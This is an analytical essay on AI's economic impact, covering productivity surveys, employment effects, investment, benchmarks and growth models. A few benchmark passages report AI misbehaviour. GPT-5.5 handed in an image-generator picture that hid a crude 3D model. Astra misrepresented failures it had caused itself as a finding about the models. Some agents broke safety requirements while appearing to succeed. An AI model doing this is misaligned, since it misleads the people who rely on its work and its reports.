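The survey is a good one. Central banks and a university recruited the executives, mostly by telephone or from business registers, and did not pay the US and UK panels, which discourages people from posing as executives. These two panels' answers about sales and employment have tracked national statistics for about a decade. The question about AI was cruder. Executives chose from five bands, and the researchers counted any gain below 5 per cent as 2.5 per cent and any larger gain as 7.5 per cent. An executive whose firm had gained half a per cent might well have chosen "no impact". But even if every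 firm that reported no impact had gained half a per cent, the average would rise only to about 0.7 per cent, well below what workers report.

Apart from exaggeration by workers, the most likely explanation for the gap is that saved time has not turned into sales. Yotzov and colleagues define productivity as sales per employee. If a lawyer writes a contract in three hours instead of four but does no extra billable work, the lawyer has saved an hour and the firm's executive correctly reports no effect on productivity.

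More than 90 per cent of executives saw no effect on employment, and the average effect was close to zero in all four countries. Over the next three years, the same executives expect productivity to rise by 1.4 per cent and employment to fall by 0.7 per cent, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American executives expect productivity to rise by about 2.25 per cent. Even if they are right, a gain of 0.75 points a year would take more than 11 years to show up in national data.

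These executives have forecast their firms' sales and employment well in the past, but they are not used to predicting the effect of a new technology. Employees in the same period expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5 per cent.

*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found larger gains in a survey of 734 senior financial executives, mostly chief financial officers. The researchers include economists at the Atlanta and Richmond Feds. According to Patria.cz's *Víkendář*, the executives reported higher productivity overall and gains of more than 2 per cent in finance and high-skill services. In the UK part of the four-country survey, no industry averaged more than 0.8 per cent over three years. Measured gains again lagged behind those executives perceived.

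Baslandze and colleagues found that executives linked the gains mainly to better products and ways of reaching customers, and less to cutting costs. Such changes may take a while to raise revenue per worker. Patria.cz reported that only about 15 per cent of the gain came from giving each worker more capital, because ordinary firms rent AI by subscription and book it as a running cost. In earlier waves of new technology, including that of the 1990s, extra capital accounted for a much larger share of the gains.

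Firms that spent nothing on AI in 2025 cited as reasons their own outdated technology, staff without the right skills, worries about misuse of data, and doubts about what AI can do. Only the doubts concern AI's capability, and a better model would do little about the other obstacles.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

In the UK survey, executives who planned to employ fewer people because of AI expected about two thirds of the reduction to come from hiring less. If firms are already hiring less because of AI, the effect should appear first among people starting their careers.

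Researchers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab use records from the payroll company ADP to compare the employment of young workers in occupations that are more and less exposed to AI, meaning those where AI could do more or less of the work. An earlier version of their study, which Yotzov and colleagues cite, found that generative AI had reduced the relative employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations by 16 per cent. A revision in August 2026 extended the data to the middle of the year and put the gap at 19 per cent (InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026)).

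If employment fell by 9 per cent in the exposed occupations and grew by 12 per cent in the others, the gap would be about 19 per cent, so a gap of that size does not mean that 19 per cent of these people lost their jobs.

The researchers tested several other explanations. The gap remains when they exclude technology companies and computing jobs, and when they account for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates. It also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Young people fared worse mainly in occupations that depend on knowledge found in textbooks and manuals, which language models handle well. Employment of experienced workers grew in occupations that depend on practice.

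The researchers call these patterns descriptive and do not claim to have isolated the effect of AI. The gap narrows when they account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI was widespread. The ADP records also show larger gaps than national surveys.

Bick and colleagues also point out that nobody measures exposure well. The usual scores explain between 5 and 53 per cent of the differences between occupations in how many workers use AI. Clerical workers, for example, rank high on predicted exposure but use AI relatively little. Some researchers, including the Stanford group, have used records of chatbot conversations to estimate exposure, but the software that sorts these conversations usually has no information about the user's occupation. It classed more than 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations as editing documents, a task that the government database lists only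 for occupations that together employ 2.4 per cent of workers. The gap the Stanford group found persists under several measures of exposure, but this is reassuring only if the measures do not share the same faults.

Humlum and Vestergaard, cited by Yotzov and colleagues, found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or employment in Denmark as of 2024. Teutloff and colleagues, cited in the same paper, studied online freelancers and found that ChatGPT cut demand for writing and translation by 20 to 50 per cent and raised demand for machine learning programming by 24 per cent. In their review for the Federal Reserve Board, Carollo and colleagues accept that AI is having some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, but think most of the transition is still ahead.

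These findings are compatible. If young workers in the most exposed jobs made up 1 per cent of the workforce, a 19 per cent fall in their number would remove about 0.2 per cent of all jobs. That loss would barely show in total employment, though it would be painful for the workers affected.

Exposure to AI does not by itself determine what happens to employment, as customer service shows. Executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues listed it both among the areas where they expect AI to replace work and among those where they expect it to help staff. One study that Yotzov and colleagues cite found large productivity gains among support agents at a software company. When agents work faster, a call centre needs fewer of them for the same number of calls, but quicker service may also lead customers to call more often.

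### Investment

The clearest effect of AI on the economy is what companies spend to build it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together invested $412 billion in 2025, about 1.31 per cent of US GDP, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). They invested $131 billion in the last quarter alone, a yearly rate of about 1.7 per cent of GDP. These totals include projects abroad and ordinary warehouses and offices, so they overstate the companies' AI investment in the United States. Epoch AI's estimate for early 2026, 1.4 per cent of GDP, excludes such projects.

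Estimates of AI investment are larger when they include broader categories of spending. Computing equipment, software and data centres made up a third of all US business investment in the third quarter of 2025, the highest share since 1947, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*. But firms would have bought much of that software and equipment even without AI.

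The Richmond Fed attributed nearly 92 per cent of US growth in the first half of 2025 to AI investment. The economist Jason Furman put the share from data centres and related spending at about 90 per cent. Mint points out that such calculations do not deduct imported equipment. If half of the extra spending had gone on imports, the Richmond Fed's figure would fall from 92 to 46 per cent.

Carollo and colleagues find that the AI boom has raised prices, including those of memory chips and software, enough to push up headline inflation. People who have never used AI are therefore already paying slightly more because of it.

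### The dispute over productivity in 2025

In 2025 the US economy grew by 2.2 per cent while employers added only about 15,000 jobs a month. More output from almost the same number of workers looks like a productivity boom. Early in 2026 the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7 per cent in 2025. He argued that the country was entering a "harvest phase", in which earlier spending on AI begins to pay off. Mint reported a lower estimate of about 1.9 per cent, slightly below the long-run average.

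The first official figure for productivity growth fell between them. In March the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported that average productivity was 2.2 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2024. It also reported growth of 2.8 per cent from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, so both sides could cite the release. CME Group reported that the Bureau later cut the 2.2 per cent figure to 2.1 per cent, after lowering its annualised estimate for the final quarter of 2025 from 2.8 to 1.8 per cent.

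Some economists changed their minds on the early data. Alex Imas had written that the gains seen in individual workplaces were not yet visible in national figures. In March 2026, after a large upward revision, Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that they were starting to appear. Revisions this large have gone in both directions, so a single release is weak evidence for either view.

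US productivity grew by 1.5 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019. Growth in 2025 was 0.7 percentage points higher than that according to the official annual figure, and 1.2 points higher according to Brynjolfsson's estimate. Time savings from AI could have added at most about 0.54 points, if every saved hour had produced output. That would explain most of the official excess, but less than half of the excess in Brynjolfsson's estimate. Executives' reports suggest that AI added about 0.1 points a year. A Realtid article on an analysis by the San Francisco Fed gives a range of 0.25 to 0.5 points, which is plausible but means that other causes account for a good part of the excess.

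The use of AI may not explain productivity growth in 2025. Mint cites San Francisco Fed research that finds underlying productivity gains were close to zero after removing the effect of the investment boom. Tighter immigration policy and a fall in temporary employment may also have raised average productivity by removing workers from less productive jobs. In the speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) notes that the labour force hardly grew in 2025, so weak hiring doesn't necessarily mean that AI was doing the work. The year was also not very unusual, since output growth has exceeded employment growth by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950.

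Timing is the most serious problem for the harvest argument. Productivity has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, and the official annual figure for 2025 is close to that average. The faster trend that Syverson dates from the middle of 2022 began before ChatGPT was released and while AI investment was still small. More Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses around then, which fits the start of the acceleration better. Carollo and colleagues likewise conclude that the pickup mostly reflects factors that predate generative AI. AI may since have begun to help sustain the faster growth, and Syverson thinks this becomes more plausible the longer the trend lasts.

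Syverson also checked whether the industries that use AI most had sped up most. They had, but the correlation was weak enough to be due to chance. Retail was the main exception, with low adoption and a large acceleration. Excluding retail more than doubles the correlation, but Syverson admits that dropping an industry because it does not fit is a risky way to reach a result.

Figures for 2026 do not settle whether AI has raised productivity growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put growth over the year to the second quarter at 2.2 per cent. For the year to the third quarter it was 2.1 per cent, despite an annualised 3.6 per cent in the final three months. AI adoption rose throughout this period, but the growth rate stayed about the same. An extra half point from AI could easily go undetected in these figures. A full point on top of the trend since 2019 would mean growth of about 3.2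 per cent a year, and so far no year-on-year figure for 2025 or 2026 has come close to that after revision.

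## What AI must be able to do before work changes broadly

If AI cannot yet do most ordinary work to the standard employers need, that would easily explain the small effects measured so far. Its ability to meet that standard depends on the task. A model may translate a menu well enough for a restaurant but be unfit to translate a contract, where a mistake costs more and takes longer to find.

### A separate threshold for each task

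The capability threshold is the level of performance at which handing a given task to AI becomes worthwhile. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, splits the question in two. A task z counts as automatable at time t if

A(t) ≥ h × α(z)

Here A(t) is AI's capability, α(z) measures people's advantage at that task, and h is the skill of the least skilled worker, so the right-hand side is what that worker would produce. A firm then assigns the task to AI only if using AI costs less than paying the person who would otherwise do it.

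Many employers would want AI to do better than the weakest worker. The formula also gives AI a single level of capability, so each better model passes the thresholds in the same order, but real models' abilities are more uneven. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test covering 11 fields, including law, biology and finance, but found it bad at software engineering. An employer can't tell from an average score whether a model has passed the threshold for a particular job.

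Chen assumes that between 40 and 80 per cent of tasks could ever be automated, and that firms would eventually hand over four fifths of those to AI. At the midpoint of that range, AI would do about 48 per cent of all tasks. Chen chose these numbers for a stress test, not as a forecast, and based them partly on studies of which tasks language models could affect.

### Helping, completing and holding a job

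A model that improves a paragraph on request is helping with a task. It completes a task if a person can hand over the assignment and use the result. Holding a job takes more, because an employee also works out what needs doing and notices when a plan no longer makes sense, often without being asked.

OpenAI's own researchers use AI heavily, but people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. In September 2026 the company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern". The system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* (2026), more than half of the successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

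### When delegating pays

An employer who gives a task to AI pays for the run, pays someone to check the result, and pays again if the result is unusable. If p is the chance of success, delegating is cheaper when

run cost + checking cost + (1 − p) × redo cost < human cost

Suppose a person can do a task for $75. An AI attempt costs $5 to run and $15 to check, and if it fails, a person does the whole task. Using AI then saves money on average if its success rate is above (5 + 15) ÷ 75, or about 27 per cent. If checking costs $45, the success rate must be above about 67 per cent. AI can therefore be worth using even if it usually fails, provided that people can spot the failures cheaply.

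| Case | Run | Checking | Average cost of a failure | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check | $5 | $15 | $75 | 27% |
| Slow check | $5 | $45 | $75 | 67% |
| Slow check, free run | $0 | $45 | $75 | 60% |
| Quick check that misses one failure in ten, at $1,000 each | $5 | $15 | $167.50 | 67% |
| Quick check, and a person repairs failed work for $30 | $5 | $15 | $30 | 0% |

In the slow-check case, making the run free lowers the break-even rate only from 67 to 60 per cent, because people still have to check the work and their time does not get cheaper when tokens do. The price of the model matters more when the run is a large part of the bill, and Kan and colleagues argue that many tasks are not worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. But prices vary widely between models. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*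 (2026) reports OpenAI's result on a test of multi-step professional assignments, in which Astra outscored Fable 5.2 at about 5 per cent of the estimated cost per task.

The last row helps explain why so many people use AI for tasks it cannot complete. If a person can turn a failed attempt into good work for $30, the total cost is at most $50, so delegating saves money even if the model never succeeds unaided.

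METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, has tried to measure directly the budget above which people deliver more improvement for the money than AI does. It calls this budget the expenditure horizon. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compared what people and AI agents spent to speed up the training of a small language model. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain. The six AI models, each with up to $10,000 a run, had horizons between zero and $3,300, so the better agents were worth using for small improvements but not for large ones. METR considers the human figure very uncertain, and the best performers in the test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, are no longer the leading models.

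### Reliability over many steps

Suppose a task takes n steps, each step succeeds with probability q, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is then

p = qⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake 37 per cent of the time. An agent that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time does so 90 per cent of the time. With the slow check above, only the second agent would be worth using. Over 1,000 steps, its success rate also falls to 37 per cent. If tasks become ten times longer, the error rate per step has to fall to about a tenth to keep the success rate the same.

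Agents that catch their own mistakes do better than this. An agent that makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps, but notices and corrects nine in ten of those mistakes, is as reliable as one that makes a mistake on 0.1 per cent of steps and corrects none.

The formula also assumes that failure is random and equally likely on every task. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, a model from 2025, succeeded every time on about a third of the software tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who learns which tasks the model always gets right can give it those tasks with little checking. A model with an average success rate near 50 per cent can therefore still do a good deal of useful work.

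Agents are less consistent on everyday errands. ShellBench tests them on jobs involving things such as emails, calendars and receipts, and runs each job three times. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored highest, but UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that it succeeded all three times on fewer than half of the jobs.

### METR's measure of task length

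The best-known test of longer work is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve relating the agent's success to the human time. The 50 per cent horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks the agent can do, which the agent usually finishes much faster than a person would.

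*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the time horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the original ChatGPT model, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By then the estimates had become very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Part of the reason is that only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) would take a person eight hours or more. In May, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours, beyond which METR regards its estimates as unreliable.

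Progress was nevertheless faster than some close observers had expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest AI time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called this and similar forecasts much too conservative.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November, using a new set of tasks that includes much longer and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. One likely reason for this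 gap is that developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answer, but such training is much harder when success is vague or slow to appear.

Succeeding half the time is also a poor standard for most work. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50 per cent horizon does not measure reliable performance at all. METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon, which was only about four hours for Mythos Preview.

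Inside AI companies, the tasks that agents can do reliably are shorter still. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach 80 per cent success on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap with METR's measure arises because METR's professionals start each task without background knowledge. Someone who knows the project may be up to ten times faster, which could account for most of the difference between four hours and 16 minutes. Naam thinks the true gap at OpenAI is about 33-fold, after extrapolating METR's measure to newer models.

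OpenAI's figures also show rapid improvement. In November, a second report, *Research acceleration* (2026), put its agents' unaided success rate at 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that work which looks finished can still need substantial correction, so employers cannot safely save money by not checking it.

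### Tests on paid work

METR's tasks are mostly about software, but other tests, such as OpenAI's GDPval, cover a wider range of occupations. In GDPval, professionals compare a model's work with that of a human expert in the same field. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points above its predecessor on GDPval v2, which has longer projects in consulting, finance and design. That difference measures progress between models but doesn't show how often the work was good enough for a client to accept.

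The Remote Labor Index, made by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as an animated advertisement or a floor plan with realistic pictures of the finished room. Human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as the one a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 met this standard on 15.8 per cent of projects. The best agent had met it on 2.5 per cent when the index came out, less than a year earlier. Anthropic has since released two better versions of Fable, so the current rate may well be higher.

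Fable 5 had a budget of $150 for each project. Under the delegation formula, a run that spent the full budget would save money only on projects that would cost more than about $950 for a person to do, even if checking the work cost nothing.

Checking these projects is also hard. For the floor plan, GPT-5.5 was supposed to draw a picture from a 3D model. It submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator instead, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen. A client would have had to open the 3D file to find out. The testers built an AI judge to check for such problems and tuned it on earlier models, but it passed newer models far too often. It passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9 per cent of projects, while human judges passed it on 6.3 per cent. Employers can't yet rely on AI to check work like this.

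Models do worse still when they have to find the relevant information themselves. AA-Briefcase simulates projects lasting several weeks, with the details scattered across thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. Fable 5 had the best score but met every criterion on only 3 per cent of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Part of the reason may be that the probabilities of meeting each criterion multiply, as they do for the steps of a long task. Work with a 90 per cent chance of meeting each of 20 independent criteria has only a 12 per cent chance of meeting them all.

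Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work and holds them to the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. The criteria they met may have been the easy ones, so the score does not mean that automation is two thirds complete. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work the models produced. In one pilot experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing so few tokens that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

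In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others. None of the six met the employee standard, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch AI's index of general capability.

These results come from one small research organisation, Epoch, whose choice of tasks makes success look further away than it is. Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates its chart-making. If testers drop each task that AI learns to do, the remaining tasks will always seem too hard for it.

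### Why test scores mislead in both directions

Most of these tests give the model a clear goal and everything it needs to reach it. Lee points out that real work often depends on other tasks and other people, that goals change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the work was done well. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test. They expect models with higher scores to be more useful, but think the tasks are too self-contained for even a high score to mean that AI could take over a profession.

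Witkin is harsher in *Against the METR graph*, concluding that we can learn almost nothing from METR's measure about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Witkin relies partly on METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work: they involve no other agents, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. The conclusion goes too far for software and AI research, where OpenAI's success rates on real tasks at least doubled in seven months. It is more persuasive for other work. On the Remote Labor Index, AI does no worse on projects that take people longer, so a 16-hour horizon in software is little help in predicting whether AI can do a 16-hour design job.

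The same tests may also understate what a firm could do with AI, because they give the model work organised for people. An insurer, for example, could ask customers to submit claims in a fixed format, send only the routine ones to an agent, have it process each claim three times, and send the claim to a clerk if the results differ. Even small changes to the set-up can matter. In ShellBench, one of Meta's models scored 56 per cent with one set of supporting software and 38 per cent with another. The Center for AI Safety improved results on its index by having a second agent criticise the first one's work before submission.

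A firm can also sell a worse product at a lower price. Chen notes that cheaper legal or financial advice could reach people who now go without. For them, AI only has to be better than no advice, which is a much lower threshold than matching a lawyer or financial adviser. But redesigning work takes time and money, so although it increases what firms can eventually get from AI, it delays the gain.

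### The drop-in worker

Some forecasters expect firms to be able to skip the redesign by using a "drop-in" worker, an AI that an employer could treat like a new remote employee, with an email account, a manager and access to the usual software. Employers already know how to hire, instruct and supervise people. If AI fitted into those arrangements, most of the delay that earlier technologies faced would disappear, and firms could take on as many AI workers as the supply of chips allowed.

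The delegation formula gives a reason to expect a jump. If an agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time on the $75 task and the employer spends $45 checking each result, the average cost is $57.50, a saving of 23 per cent. If a better agent succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the employer trusts it enough to make only spot checks, at an average of $1 a task, the cost falls to $6.75, a saving of 91 per cent. Most of the extra saving comes from no longer checking everything. The employer can stop doing that only once the agent is reliable enough, so a modest final improvement in reliability could matter more than all the earlier ones.

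AI use can grow quickly among people who face few obstacles to it. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use rose by 62 per cent in one month, to $2,400 in October at the prices outside customers pay. But these researchers work for the supplier and know its models unusually well, so an ordinary firm would probably increase its use more slowly.

The argument assumes that the employer does not have to reorganise anything, and Epoch's test suggests that no current model makes this possible. A future model might, but it would still face some obstacles that these tests barely measure.

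One of them is tacit knowledge, the part of a job that nobody has written down, such as which client hates phone calls or why the old database lists some customers twice. METR compares its horizons to what a new hire or outside contractor could do, and expects less of AI in work that depends on knowing the project well. New employees lack this knowledge too, but pick it up within months, so the lack of it is no objection to the drop-in argument if AI can learn on the job in the same way. If the employer has to write everything down first, it is doing the reorganisation that the drop-in worker was supposed to make unnecessary.

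Employers already answer for their employees' mistakes, so liability is less of a barrier than it may seem. It mainly raises the cost of errors that go uncaught, as in the fourth row of the table. In some occupations, however, rules require a person to do the work. Chen lists legal practice, financial advice and aviation among the regulated fields where AI is more likely to assist people than replace them, at least in the near term.

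Employers may also be slow to trust AI. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued in May that a new record on METR's test would not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. Companies have some reason for caution. In ShellBench, about 10 per cent of the attempts that produced broadly the right result still broke at least one safety requirement, which an employer who checked only the result would have missed. Trust can grow as a model builds a record of good work, but that takes time even if the ability arrives suddenly.

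A remote worker also can't lay bricks or lift a patient out of bed. AI is improving at physical work, and Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's claim that the model beat most specialised systems at controlling a simulated two-armed robot. But even a perfect controller needs a robot, and factories can't build robots as fast as a company can start more copies of a model. If much physical work proves to be a bottleneck, it will limit the value of automating the office work around it.

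These obstacles make a sudden change across the whole economy less likely, but particular kinds of office work could still change abruptly. If many tasks require only slightly more capability than AI has now, a single new model could take over all of them. If the capability required varies evenly from task to task, steadily better models will take over tasks at a steady pace. Epoch's results are consistent with both possibilities. The best models already meet about two thirds of the criteria but complete none of the tasks to standard, so many tasks may be almost within reach. But the remaining criteria may be much harder to meet for some tasks than for others, in which case the change would be gradual.

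## From gains on tasks to growth of the whole economy

If AI halves the cost of drafting contracts, national output barely changes, because the economy spends very little on it. Economists forecast AI's effect on growth by applying this reasoning to all tasks at once. Their forecasts range from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year to 15 or more, although many start from the same formula.

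### Adding up the savings

Suppose producing everything in an economy costs $100, and $10 of that pays for one kind of task. If the task becomes 20 per cent cheaper, producers save $2, which they can use to produce more, so total factor productivity rises by about 2 per cent. They may also start using more of the cheaper task, but this adds almost nothing if the change is small and they had already chosen the cheapest mix. The economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that, in an efficient economy, a small percentage saving on any activity raises total factor productivity by that percentage multiplied by the activity's cost as a share of GDP.

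For AI, the formula becomes

gain in total factor productivity = share of tasks affected × saving on each × labour's share of cost

It includes labour's share because the studies behind these forecasts measure how much labour AI saves, and most tasks also need equipment and buildings.

Daron Acemoglu used this formula to get his estimate of about 0.07 points a year, and *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) used it to get 0.68 points. Both calculate the share of tasks affected by multiplying the share AI could help with by the share of those where using AI would be profitable. The table gives the inputs as listed in MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

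| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could help with, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those where AI would pay | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Labour cost saved on each | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

Aghion and Bunel differ most from Acemoglu on how many tasks AI could help with. Using their figure for that input alone triples his ten-year gain to 2 per cent. Adding their assumption about where using AI is profitable raises it to 4.3 per cent, and adding their larger saving per task raises it to 6.4 per cent.

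Acemoglu took the 20 per cent from a study that assessed, task by task, whether a language model could greatly reduce the time needed. Aghion and Bunel preferred a study of the abilities that jobs require, which gave about 60 per cent for the United States. This broader definition probably includes a lot of work that AI helps with only slightly. Yet Aghion and Bunel apply a 40 per cent saving to all of it, a figure that comes from programmers, analysts and customer service staff, whose work suits language models unusually well. Together, the 60 and 40 per cent figures probably overstate the gains from the AI of 2024.

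But Acemoglu was probably too cautious about how fast costs would fall. The 23 per cent comes from a study of computer vision at the prices of the time. It projected that this share would reach about 50 per cent after ten years if costs fell by 22 per cent a year, and about 80 per cent if they halved every year. By Epoch AI's estimate, the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen much faster than that, although the cost of having people check the work has not.

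Acemoglu's first two inputs also imply that AI would affect 4.6 per cent of the economy after ten years. Americans' use of AI passed that level in late 2025. The time savings that workers report would raise output by about 1.1 per cent, which is more than he expected for the whole decade. But the average gain that executives report is less than half of the gain he expected.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's institute, uses a version of the formula to build three scenarios for 2030 but attaches no probabilities to them.

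| Scenario | Share of tasks done with AI | Gain in total factor productivity | Gain in GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Substantial | 12% | 3.1% | 8.3% |
| Extreme | 30% | 13.4% | 32% |

GDP rises by more than total factor productivity because firms that replace workers with AI also install more capital. In the extreme scenario, GDP is growing by 15 per cent a year by 2030, close to the rate Moll and MacAskill bet on. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that unemployment in that scenario reaches nearly 12 per cent.

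### An experiment with thirteen models

Acemoglu, Aghion and Bunel took their savings per task from studies of early models. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) tried to measure how the saving grows as models improve. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own fields, such as evaluating a supplier's contract. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Merali randomly assigned each person one of 13 AI models or no AI. Acceptable work earned $15, and work that expert graders scored at least 5 out of 7 earned $30, so people had a reason to be quick and careful.

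People with AI earned 81 per cent more basic pay per minute than people without it. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8 per cent.

The 8 per cent figure is fairly weak evidence. It only just passes the usual test of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.04). Merali also treated people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so part of the apparent trend may reflect the difference between having AI and not having it. On tasks that required several steps in other software, such as making a chart and emailing it, the improvement was only 4.8 per cent a year and could have been due to chance. But participants used a simple chat window, so the experiment could not measure what today's agents save by doing whole tasks themselves.

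On the analytical and writing tasks, people without AI earned an average grade of 3.5 out of 7. The strongest models scored above 6 when they worked alone, but people using them scored only about 4.3, the same as people using much weaker models. If people commonly make strong models' work worse, firms will get much of the benefit of better models only when they let AI finish the work, which is safe only if the AI is reliable.

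Merali then projected the results forward. People with AI were 1.81 times as productive as people without it. After five more years of 8 per cent improvements they would be 2.75 times as productive, a gain of 175.1 per cent. Merali used this midpoint to represent the whole decade and put it into the formula:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 0.20, or 20 per cent over ten years

This estimate is too high, even if the 8 per cent trend continues. The formula should use the share of cost saved, but Merali used the increase in productivity. Someone who is 2.75 times as productive needs 36 per cent of the time, so the saving is 64 per cent and the gain is about 7 per cent. The gain could reach about 12 per cent if firms used more of the cheaper work and kept spending the same share of their budgets on it. Even if AI did these tasks at no cost, a saving of 100 per cent, the formula would give only 11 per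 cent.

Merali also assumed that AI would pay on every task it could help with, because running a model costs little compared with a professional's wages. If it pays on only 50 per cent of those tasks, the share Aghion and Bunel use, the gain falls from 7 to about 3.6 per cent. With Acemoglu's share of 23 per cent, it falls to 1.7 per cent. Using the midpoint lowers the estimate, since the saving would have reached 76 per cent by the end of the decade, but the effect is small.

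### Bottleneck tasks

Hulten's theorem holds only for small changes because it uses today's cost shares. Once a task is nearly free, the economy spends almost nothing on it, and making it even cheaper is worth very little. Tasks that AI can't do then take up more and more of total spending.

How quickly this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is zero, production follows a fixed recipe, and extra flour doesn't help a baker who has run out of eggs. If σ is 1, each task keeps the same share of spending whatever its price. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 but note that published estimates range from below 1 to above it.

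At σ = 0.5, total output has a simple form:

output = 1 ÷ (average of 1/y over all tasks)

Here y is the amount of each task relative to today, so output starts at 1. Suppose AI makes a fraction f of tasks free and does as much of them as anyone wants. For those tasks 1/y is zero. If the people who used to do them stay idle, y is still 1 for the other tasks, the average is 1 − f, and

output = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

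If those people move to the remaining tasks, each remaining task gets 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as much labour. The average is then (1 − f) × (1 − f), and

output = 1 ÷ (1 − f)²

| Share of tasks made free | Output by Hulten's formula | Output if freed workers stay idle | Output if freed workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 10 | 100 |

Hulten's formula understates the gain here, and the error becomes very large as f approaches 1. It can also overstate the gain. If AI made people a thousand times as productive at a fifth of tasks, entering that increase as Merali did would multiply output about 200 times, but the table shows that output could rise by at most 56 per cent.

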